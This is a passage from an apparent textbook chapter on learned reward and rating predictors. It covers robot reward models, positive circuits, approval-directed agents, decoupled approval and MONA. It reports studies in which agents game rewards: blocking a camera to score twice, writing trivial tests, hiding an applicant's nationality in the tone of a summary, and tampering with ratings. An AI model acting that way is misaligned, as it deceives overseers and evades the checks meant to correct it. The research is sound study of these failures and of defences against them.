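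### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues found such an error in two reward models that score video of a robot against a written instruction. Neither model is purely a predictor of human ratings.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on over a million recordings, including expert robot demonstrations, videos of people, simulations and failed attempts. For a successful demonstration, the target score rises evenly from the first frame to the last. A program also generated comparisons without further human labelling, on the assumption that a success is better than a failure, a recording of the requested task is better than one of a different task, and a video played forwards is better than one that is partly rewound.

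Lee and colleagues trained the second, RoboReward-8B, on about 45,000 scored examples. They gave every successful demonstration a 5. To create examples with lower scores, they cut videos short or had language models write instructions that the video satisfied only partly or not at all. Human evaluators scored some of the examples for progress, so this model is closer to a rating predictor.

In the main task, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. A diffusion policy controls the arm. This is a neural network that generates short sequences of movements by removing noise from random numbers in several steps. It had learned from demonstrations and never trained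 on a learned reward. Luo and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts per run, using Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of each attempt as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same policy on true completion, which the simulator computes from how far the middle drawer has opened.

Each policy was tested on 512 fixed starting situations, and outcomes were taken from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models have no access to. Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9 points, and both rose in all five runs. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points. Wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points, which was too small a change to distinguish from zero.

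The policies also ran without further training on a physical Franka robot arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. Each robot figure in the table comes from 120 trials, which cover three training runs for the trained policies. All figures are percentages of attempts, and the last row shows a repair described later in this section.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
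|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | – | – |
| True completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer, re-rendered | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

On the physical robot, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than the policies trained on true completion, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The difference in their success rates was too small to detect in 120 trials. Success rates rose under both rewards, so a developer who tracked only success would have missed the additional wrong-drawer errors.

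The extra wrong-object failures mostly came from situations where the robot had already been failing. In a second study, with a different starting policy and cabinet layout, Luo and colleagues compared the outcome in each situation before and after training on Robometer. Across five runs, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Robometer gave most ordinary failures low scores because the robot had achieved little, so opening any drawer raised the score.

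### How an overall accuracy of 0.85 hid the problem

A common accuracy measure for such a model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 overall, but only 0.539 between successes and wrong-object failures, hardly better than guessing.

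The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Let $W$ be the number of wrong-object failures and $N$ the number of other failures. Then

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{W} + (1-\lambda) A_{N}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{W}{W+N}$$

where $A_W$ and $A_N$ are the AUROCs of successes against each kind. The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. With $A_N = .914$,

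$$0.17 \times .539 + 0.83 \times .914 \approx .850$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about .76. The second study had a similar result: Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not ($A_W = .372$), yet its overall AUROC was .813. Overall AUROC rises when more of a policy's failures are obvious, even if the reward model is no better.

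Luo and colleagues traced the error by scoring the same videos under different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to about .01 or .02. With "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer still averaged .747, while videos of it opening the top drawer averaged .602. So Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B had the same problem, even though its training examples included successful videos paired with altered instructions.

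### Checking the reward before training

The earlier analysis of KL penalties showed that training at first makes an outcome more likely if it scores above the policy's average. Luo and colleagues use this as a check before training. They run the starting policy once on the test situations, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the candidate reward. If the mean score of wrong-object failures is above the average for all attempts, the check predicts that training will make them more common. In the first drawer study, wrong-object failures averaged .61, successes .64 and all attempts .32, so the check predicts more wrong-object failures even though successes score highest. The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

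An outcome should be compared with whatever the policy could do instead, which in the drawer task is any other attempt. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby, and the starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. A policy that learned to prefer one position would stack more of whichever cube was there, so the relevant comparison was between decoy and target stacks.

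Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks from the second position. With a nearly red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged .67 and target stacks .55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that the robot would learn to stack the decoy, and the rate of decoy stacking rose from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the two cubes, they predicted no increase, and training eliminated decoy stacks and raised success to 88%.

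A third arrangement put the target back in the first position and alternated between the nearly red decoy and a blue one. The attempts with the nearly red decoy, taken alone, suggested that the policy would come to choose the target less often. But the policy chose positions in much the same way for both decoys, and the two sets of attempts together favoured the target's position. Decoy stacks again disappeared. The check can therefore give the wrong answer if the developer misjudges which outcomes compete.

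The predictions were right in all nine studies that trained the full network, and seven of those predictions were made before training. This is good evidence for the method, although the studies cover only two tasks and the researchers knew which failure to look for. A separate set of drawer experiments used a much simpler policy, which only chose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In those experiments, the later change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of .80 with the gap between the mean score of those failures and the overall mean, but a correlation of .10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

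### Repairing a reward that fails the check

Training more gently did not solve the problem, so the reward had to change. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures had already risen slightly a quarter of the way through training, and they kept rising at every later measurement.

Luo and colleagues removed the credit that Robometer gave for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, they restored the scene at each of the eight moments that Robometer scores, returned every object that the instruction did not name to its original place, and rendered the images again. In the new images of a wrong-object failure, the robot's arm has moved but the upper drawer hasn't. These failures' mean score fell from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27, while successes still averaged .61.

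Training on the re-rendered images raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and no decoy stacks remained. On the physical robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. Their success rates were about the same. Re-rendering the images without resetting any objects did not fix the problem, so the reset was responsible for the improvement.

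They also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. After training on this rule, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer and so would have earned no reward.

The re-rendering method needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset objects. It also hides all changes to unnamed objects, including damage. A kitchen robot that knocked over a glass while putting a plate away would score as if the glass were still standing.

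For a predictor of human ratings, labelling some of the policy's own failures may be more practical. Luo and colleagues tested something similar by fitting a small success classifier to 384 drawer attempts, some of them by policies from earlier training runs. The simulator labelled the attempts, but a person could have labelled them from the videos. In the second drawer study, training on this classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, whereas training on Robometer had raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8.

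### A test procedure for a rating predictor

The following procedure adapts this check to human ratings and adds a search for errors too rare to appear in a small sample.

1. **Sample the starting policy.** Run it several hundred times in the situations it will face during training. The old rated data are a poor substitute, because they may contain a different mix of behaviour. In 500 attempts, a failure with a frequency of 1% appears about five times, but one with a frequency of 0.1% has a 61% chance of not appearing at all.

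2. **Group the attempts by what happened.** People should do this without seeing the predicted ratings, and should separate failures that look like success from failures that achieve nothing. For the kitchen robot, a plate leaning against the cupboard door belongs in a different group from a plate still on the counter.

3. **Compare each harmful group with what it competes with.** In the earlier cupboard example with near-misses at 0.8, the AUROC is a perfect 1, both overall and between successes and near-misses. But the near-misses score well above the overall mean, so this comparison gives a warning that the AUROC does not. The developer should collect more ratings of such a group, refit the predictor and repeat the comparison.

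4. **Have people re-rate the behaviour with the highest scores.** Group means describe the start of training, while strong optimisation favours the highest individual scores. Across nearly 21,000 attempts by the starting and trained policies in the second drawer study, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. In simulation or with a language model, the predictor can score a very large sample without any human time. If the kitchen robot balances a plate on the kettle once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 50,000 will contain about 50 cases, and their predicted rating of 8 puts them at the top of the list. People then rate the top few dozen afresh, and a large gap between their ratings and the predictions means that the predictor is not ready to optimise.

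The re-rating only helps if people can see what went wrong, so they may need a better view than the original raters had. All the samples come from the starting policy, so the procedure cannot reveal the predictor's errors on behaviour that appears only during training. In a long training run, the developer has to repeat it with samples from the current policy.

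## Choosing how far ahead the agent optimises

Once the predictor passes these tests, a designer must still decide whether the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating now or maximises the sum of predicted ratings over many later steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ controls this. The right horizon depends on what people mean when they give a rating, so a poor choice can make the agent fail even if its predictor makes no mistakes.

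### What a rating means

Suppose the kitchen robot can put a plate away in three steps, or in five if it goes round the table. One owner rates only the immediate result, so every step gets 0 except the last, which gets 1. The robot then has to look ahead, because the predicted immediate rating is 0 for both lifting the plate and standing still.

Another owner rates each step by how much it helps, giving 1 to every step of the short route and 0.8 to every step of the detour. A myopic robot takes the short route. A robot that adds up the ratings takes the detour, because its five steps total 4 and the short route's three steps total only 3. Each rating already includes the benefit of getting the plate into the cupboard, so adding them up counts that benefit once per step.

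A rating can also express improvement on the agent's current behaviour, as in the earlier example of the owner who stopped praising the robot for rinsing. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the return to expect from state $s$ under the current policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. The improvement, or advantage, is

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

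It falls to zero as the agent adopts a good action. For a mediocre action, it goes from positive to negative once the agent has learned a better one.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people rate this way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares, and told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, but people rated its first step differently depending on what the dog had done before. On a scale from -50 to 50, the step earned an average of 9.8 from people who had watched a bad dog, -18.3 for an alright dog and -10.8 for a good one.

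Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each rating $f$ to adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. If the ratings equal the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. The designer has no horizon to choose, because the trainer has already looked ahead. COACH does without a rating predictor too. A predictor fitted to ratings of this kind would go out of date as the policy improved, however well it matched the old ratings.

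One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. In one test, TAMER failed as in the rinsing example, when a robot that had learned to stay put began to move after a single, weaker reward for staying. The comparison favours COACH, however, because the trainer relied on techniques that suit it.

### How people use ratings in practice

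In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people give ratings as rewards for the learner to collect or as comments on what it just did. They asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each dog made a single move, and people responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (-1) to a few treats (+1).

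The researchers then added up each person's ratings for a six-move loop that runs up the path and back through the garden to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog that cared enough about future treats would therefore do better to keep circling than to enter the house. Participants did believe that the dog valued praise, since 92% said it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, but they did not rate as if it would repeat the loop to get more.

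In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, and on the last day it walked the loop. The total was smaller, averaging +0.67, but 24 of them still gave the loop more praise than punishment. Their praise for correct steps had declined during training but had not disappeared.

This favours treating ratings as comments, and therefore using a short horizon, but some people's comments would not help a myopic agent. In the first experiment, 17 people broadly praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. A myopic agent trained on those ratings would have little reason to prefer walking towards the house.

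### How a far-sighted agent circles for praise

In 2012, Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named such a loop a positive circuit and showed how it can stop an agent from ever finishing its task. Suppose the robot's owner gives 0.2 for every wipe of the counter and 1 for putting the last plate away, which ends the session. A robot that wipes forever expects

$$0.2 + 0.2\gamma + 0.2\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{1-\gamma}$$

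The wiping is worth more than 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.8. It is worth 2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 20 at $\gamma = 0.99$, where the owner would have to rate the finished job above 20 to get it done. At $\gamma = 1$, no finite rating is enough.

The threshold does not depend on how far away the goal is, provided that the steps on the way there also earn 0.2. If the robot needs $n$ such steps before the one that finishes the job, heading for the goal is worth

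$$0.2\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n$$

and subtracting the value of the loop leaves $\gamma^n\left(1 - \frac{0.2}{1-\gamma}\right)$, which again changes sign at 0.8.

Errors in the predictor can also create a circuit. If the predictor overrates a repeatable action by 0.05, a myopic robot overvalues that action by 0.05, but a robot with $\gamma = 0.99$ overvalues repeating it forever by 5.

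Positive circuits are common because people praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone examined the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. All but one gave more praise than punishment, and the exception gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave mostly praise.

Knox and Stone tested the effect of far-sightedness by training new agents on the predictors from 19 Mountain Car trainers, using discount factors from 0 to 1 with each predictor. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 predictors produced agents that failed to climb the hill within the 400-step limit, and at $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 did. Yet with every predictor, the agent collected more predicted reward at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$.

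However, the original trainers had trained myopic agents and might have rated a far-sighted one differently, so in a second study 42 people each trained an agent live at one of five discount factors. The agent moved around a 30-square grid on which the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps, and training stopped after five successes or 300 steps. Success became less common as the discount factor rose. Agents at $\gamma = 0$ reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents at $\gamma = 0.9$ (p = 0.03) or $\gamma = 1$ (p = 0.0006). The difference from $\gamma = 0.7$ was not significant, but each group had only seven to ten people.

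The trainers did adapt their feedback. Everyone at $\gamma = 0$ gave more praise than punishment, whereas most people at 0.99 and 1 mostly punished. But 35 of the 42 predictors still contained a positive circuit, so people cannot easily avoid creating one, even when the agent's behaviour gives them a reason to avoid it.

### Restarting the task instead of ending it

A far-sighted agent avoids the goal because reaching it ends the positive ratings. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) removed this incentive by making the task continuing, so that the agent returns to the start after reaching the goal and keeps collecting ratings.

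In a task that never ends, adding the same amount $c$ to every rating adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy, which leaves their order unchanged. In a task that ends after $n$ steps, it adds $c(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$, so generous ratings favour whichever policy lasts longest. Suppose a robot needs four steps rated 0.2 and a fifth rated 1 to finish a job. If it can then start another, it averages 0.36 per step, more than the 0.2 it would get by wiping forever.

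The researchers repeated the grid study with this change and 107 usable participants. Success no longer fell as the discount factor rose, except at $\gamma = 1$, where an endless task makes every sum of rewards infinite. Agents at $\gamma = 0.99$ had the highest rate of full success, but it was not significantly higher than at the other settings below 1.

Far-sighted agents also coped better when their usual route was blocked. Knox and Stone tested the successfully trained agents with an obstacle on the shortest route. Of the 19 trained at $\gamma = 0.99$, nine still found the goal, compared with one of 14 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and none at lower values. When the agents instead started from squares off the usual route, 18 of those 19 reached the goal from every square tested. A far-sighted agent can learn where the praised steps lead, whereas a myopic one learns only which step people praise in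 each place, which doesn't help it when the route changes.

The remedy weakens in larger tasks. In the grid study, the agent recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, which would be impossible in a realistic environment. Knox and Stone therefore tried a planner that mostly updates states near the agent. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a continuing task, the agent took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 with the full calculation. They suspect that praise is again the cause, because it gives familiar squares positive values while distant ones stay at their initial value of zero, so the agent keeps returning to the familiar squares.

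A trainer could instead keep the episodes and punish almost everything, so that the agent seeks the goal to end the punishment. But an agent trained this way will end the episode by any quicker means, such as crashing. When the grid had a pit closer than the goal, the full calculation still worked much better in the continuing task than in the one with episodes. With episodes, the planner that looked mainly at nearby states did better than the full calculation, probably because it was worse at finding circuits with net positive reward.

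### Choosing actions by approval

An owner will soon notice a robot that wipes the same counter all afternoon. A long horizon is more dangerous when the agent finds a plan that people don't notice or don't understand, such as turning the kitchen camera to the wall and collecting praise for a job it never did.

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, and *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) builds on the idea. Like TAMER, such an agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating, but it predicts the rating an overseer would give after thinking the action over. It has no reason to turn the camera to the wall unless the overseer would approve of that particular step.

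The argument for this design is that its mistakes should be milder. An agent with a slightly wrong long-term goal may have reason to acquire money or control, since these help with almost any goal. An agent that follows approval acquires them only if the overseer, or the model that predicts the overseer, rates doing so highly. A careless overseer is therefore likely to get a mediocre agent rather than one that works against them. However, the agent can be no better than the overseer's judgement. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

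A short horizon does not stop an agent from tampering with its ratings. Suppose the robot can press a button that adds 5 to the next rating the owner's app records. The owner would rate pressing the button at -1 and wiping the counter at +1, but the app records +4 and +1, so even a myopic robot learns to press the button.

Uesato and colleagues' remedy is decoupled approval, in which the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a person to rate the other, and training applies the rating only to the rated action. If the robot currently chooses each action half the time, the button adds an average of 2.5 to each recorded rating. The ratings become 3.5 for wiping and 1.5 for pressing, so wiping still leads by the true difference of 2.

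In general, let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the person's true rating of it, and $c$ the amount that the other, executed action adds to the record. The average update to the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right]$$

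The expectation splits into a product because the agent drew the two actions independently. The last factor is zero because a policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so tampering does not change the average update.

The proof requires that tampering adds the same amount to the approval whichever action the agent asks about. The guarantee would not cover a robot that persuaded its owner to like button-pressing in particular, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes many realistic kinds of tampering. They also assume that people know the environment well enough to judge an action's long-term consequences. In a simulated 3D environment with artificial approval that met this assumption, standard algorithms learned to tamper, whereas decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well.

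### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

An agent can also influence its later rewards through its ordinary work, without touching the rating system. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study cases where at least two steps are jointly necessary for an undeserved reward and neither is enough alone. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, chooses the action

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right]$$

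where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step will help later on. If $r^I$ is zero and a rating predictor supplies the approval, this is TAMER's rule.

Farquhar and colleagues analyse MONA using control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if its action can affect the score it maximises by changing that quantity. They prove that under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has such an incentive over every state and reward from the present step to the end of the episode. Under MONA, it has one only over the immediate state, reward and approval. Its action still changes what happens later, but the score no longer includes later rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, such as by making a bad step look good to the overseer.

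If the approval reward $r^A$ is good enough, the short horizon does not reduce performance. If $r^A$ equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn after the step, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the future reward that an expert's policy would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. This second guarantee follows from policy improvement, a standard result about an agent that makes the best single choice assuming the expert takes over afterwards.

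In the main experiment, a language model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also reinforced the way the model had written them, so it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the code reward did not affect test-writing. The model earned less reward during training, but its code did better on good tests that the researchers had held back. Both methods used exactly the same rewards, and this was the pattern over ten runs of each.

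The starting model was already good at programming, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They note that this may have affected what it learned.

The simplest experiment uses a small grid with two boxes, where the agent should push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the second box always earns more than the extra steps subtract. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera. A myopic agent, with approval calculated from the intended behaviour, pushed in one box and stopped.

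Farquhar and colleagues also tried intermediate horizons, in which the agent counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and relies on approval for everything after that. Longer horizons made camera-blocking more likely. But when they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera. A designer without access to the true outcome would have more trouble finding such a horizon.

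### When approval depends on results

MONA's protection relies on overseers approving an action before they see its results. A third experiment compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA it did not, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

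The researchers then replaced the overseer's judgement with a measured result. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and its score became the approval for the summary. The agent was still myopic, but the approval now included the future reward that myopic training had excluded. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it.

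This dependence varies in degree. Approval is safest when overseers ask whether the step would help them complete the task themselves, though this limits the agent to plans they could carry out. They can be more permissive by predicting how useful the step will be to the agent, which the main MONA experiments approximate. If they consult a prediction market instead, traders might spot the hidden nationality and bet on a high score, and the overseers would then approve the summary without knowing why. If they score the step by its real outcome, they have recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. A rating predictor has the same problem when it is trained on ratings people gave after seeing the results.

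### Learned approval in the camera task

In the camera task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval exactly from a known good policy, which nobody has in a real task. Heath (2026) replaced this calculation with a learned model in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He trained one classifier to predict whether a step belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to exploitation, and used the difference between the two probabilities as approval. The table compares his best run with results from the data the MONA researchers released.

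| Training | Exploitation | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The agent with learned approval never exploited the camera, but it also failed to do the task in about 88% of episodes. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, or about 30 full-length episodes. Heath points out that it may have avoided the exploit because it was too weak to carry it out. Blocking the camera and then scoring twice is harder than pushing in one box, so an agent that rarely manages the easier task would rarely manage the exploit, whatever its objective.

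Longer training could raise the rate of intended behaviour, or it could let the agent find errors in the learned approval. A useful comparison would be an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the same 1,536 steps. If that agent also never blocked the camera, the 0% would be no evidence about learned approval. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs.

One of Heath's classifiers learned from examples of exploitation, so somebody had to recognise the exploit beforehand, but MONA's main attraction is that it can prevent plans nobody has recognised. The experiment therefore does not show whether a predictor fitted to ordinary human ratings would give the same protection.

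### What a short horizon costs and what it leaves unsolved

A myopic agent misses good plans that people don't understand, as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained on human approval would probably never have learned it. But the score in Go is exactly what the designer wants, so a surprising plan that wins is good. When the reward may be wrong, a surprising plan with a high score could be good or could exploit the error, and people may be unable to tell which. The case for a short horizon is therefore strongest where people can judge a step better than anyone can measure the result. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor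 and correct.

Short horizons also make more work for people, who have to think through the consequences of each step instead of leaving that to the agent. Knox and Stone call this micromanagement.

Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a model trained myopically may still learn to plan ahead. Language models, for example, are trained to predict one word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. MONA removes the reward for plans that exploit later steps, but a model might have learned to pursue such plans elsewhere, or might find one whose first step happens to earn approval. The control-incentive theorem concerns what training rewards, so it cannot rule out either possibility.

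A related objection is that anyone who could give perfect approval could also turn it into a perfect reward, making the short horizon unnecessary. Defenders of approval reply that real feedback is never perfect, and that an error in approving one step usually does less harm than an error in a reward the agent pursues over many steps. The loan experiment supports this for one kind of error, since the same flawed rewards led to hidden signalling under ordinary training but not under MONA.

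No choice of horizon prevents exploitation that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, even if it had not designed the tests to allow this. Flattery in a single reply and the plate on the kettle are also single-step exploits. MONA only replaces the problem of judging a long plan with that of judging each step. The designer therefore has to keep every step small enough for people to judge, and how small that is depends on the actions available to the agent.

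## Designing the set of actions

The designer of the kitchen robot also decides which actions it can choose from. The robot could pick from three whole jobs, such as washing the plates, or it could set the speed of every joint twenty times a second. A larger or finer set of actions allows better behaviour, but it also contains more actions that the predictor overrates, and people can rate a smaller share of the set.

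### How overestimation grows with the number of actions

In the earlier example of three equally good actions with normally distributed errors, the predictor overrated the robot's choice by 0.85 on average. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived the effect for any number of actions when the errors are uniform. Suppose $m$ actions deserve the same rating, and the predictor's error on each is independent and equally likely to take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The robot picks the action with the largest error, $E$. This is below $x$ only if all $m$ errors are, so

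$$P(E \le x) = \left(\frac{x+\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}\right)^m$$

The rescaled error $Y = (E+\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $m y^{m-1}$. Its average is

$$\int_0^1 y \cdot m y^{m-1}\,dy = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

Converting back to the original scale gives the expected overestimate:

$$2\varepsilon\,\frac{m}{m+1} - \varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

The overestimate is $0.33\varepsilon$ for two actions, $0.82\varepsilon$ for 10 and $0.98\varepsilon$ for 100. It levels off because no uniformly distributed error can exceed $\varepsilon$. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so the overestimate keeps growing slowly as actions are added.

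Overestimation does no harm when the actions really are equally good, because any choice is then right. It matters when one action is better. Suppose one action deserves a 0.5, all the others deserve a 0, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. Half the time, the best action's prediction is above 0.5, where no other prediction can reach it. The rest of the time it has to beat every rival, which becomes less likely as rivals multiply. The robot picks the best action with probability

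$$\frac12 + \frac{1 - 2^{-m}}{m}$$

or 88% of the time with two actions, 60% with 10 and 51% with 100.

More actions also mean fewer ratings for each. Suppose people give 1,000 ratings, each with random noise of standard deviation 0.3, and the predictor averages the ratings of each action. If all the actions are equally good, the predictor overrates the robot's choice by about 0.05 with 10 actions, 0.24 with 100 and 0.97 with 1,000. A predictor that generalises between similar actions would do better, but only where similar actions deserve similar ratings.

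When an agent learns a value function from environment reward, overestimation can compound, because an overestimate for one state becomes part of the training target for the state before it. In Thrun and Schwartz's experiments with a simulated robot that had five actions, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one type of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still calls overestimation pervasive in reinforcement learning. A myopic agent that maximises predicted ratings avoids the compounding, because the predictor's training targets are ratings that people gave, but it still tends to pick an overrated action at each step.

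### Rare flaws and best-of-n

Some prediction errors are rare but very large, like the high prediction for balancing a plate on the kettle. If one action in 1,000 has such an error, a random set of $m$ actions contains at least one with probability $1 - 0.999^m$, which is 1% for a set of 10 and 63% for a set of 1,000. An agent that takes the action with the highest prediction will choose one of these actions whenever the set contains one.

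The benefit of a larger set grows much more slowly than the risk. Suppose the predictor rates all the other actions correctly, and their true ratings are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 actions then has an average rating of 1.54 and the best of 1,000 has an average of 3.24, so the gain roughly doubles while the risk rises 63-fold. If a flawed action has a true rating of -10, the expected true rating of the agent's choice is 1.4 with 10 actions, 1.3 with 100 and -5.1 with 1,000.

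*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a fixed policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicted what each sequence would do, and a hand-written formula scored the prediction, rewarding progress and penalising broken safety rules. The robot then carried out the sequence with the highest score. To make the scores imperfect, the researchers added noise to the predicted positions of objects, or made the simulator's arm respond too strongly or too weakly to commands.

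In one group of tasks about human safety, the robot completed 82% of attempts safely when it chose from 30 candidates, but only 70% when it chose from 75. The share of attempts with a safety violation rose from 10% to 18%. Each percentage comes from 50 attempts, so safe completions fell by six. Khattar and colleagues selected this group because it showed the effect. Across all 60 tasks, safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for a perfect scorer. The scorer's errors therefore removed about half of the possible gain in safe completion on average. They removed a larger share of the possible reduction in violations, which fell from 10.3% to 9.1% but would have fallen to 4.5% with a perfect scorer.

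A more controlled comparison used the same saved decisions and varied only how many of the 75 candidate actions were available. The researchers discarded every candidate that the scorer predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining one with the best progress score. With noisy object positions, this rule chose an action that was actually unsafe 95 times when it had five candidates and 161 times when it had 75. A safety filter that relies on the same scorer cannot catch these actions, because the scorer predicts that they are safe.

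### How continuous actions expose a predictor's errors

If an action is a continuous quantity, such as the force of a grip, the robot cannot compare the predictions for every possible value. One way to extend TAMER to such actions is to train a second network, the actor, which outputs an action $a = \mu_\theta(s)$. Training moves the actor's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the predicted rating:

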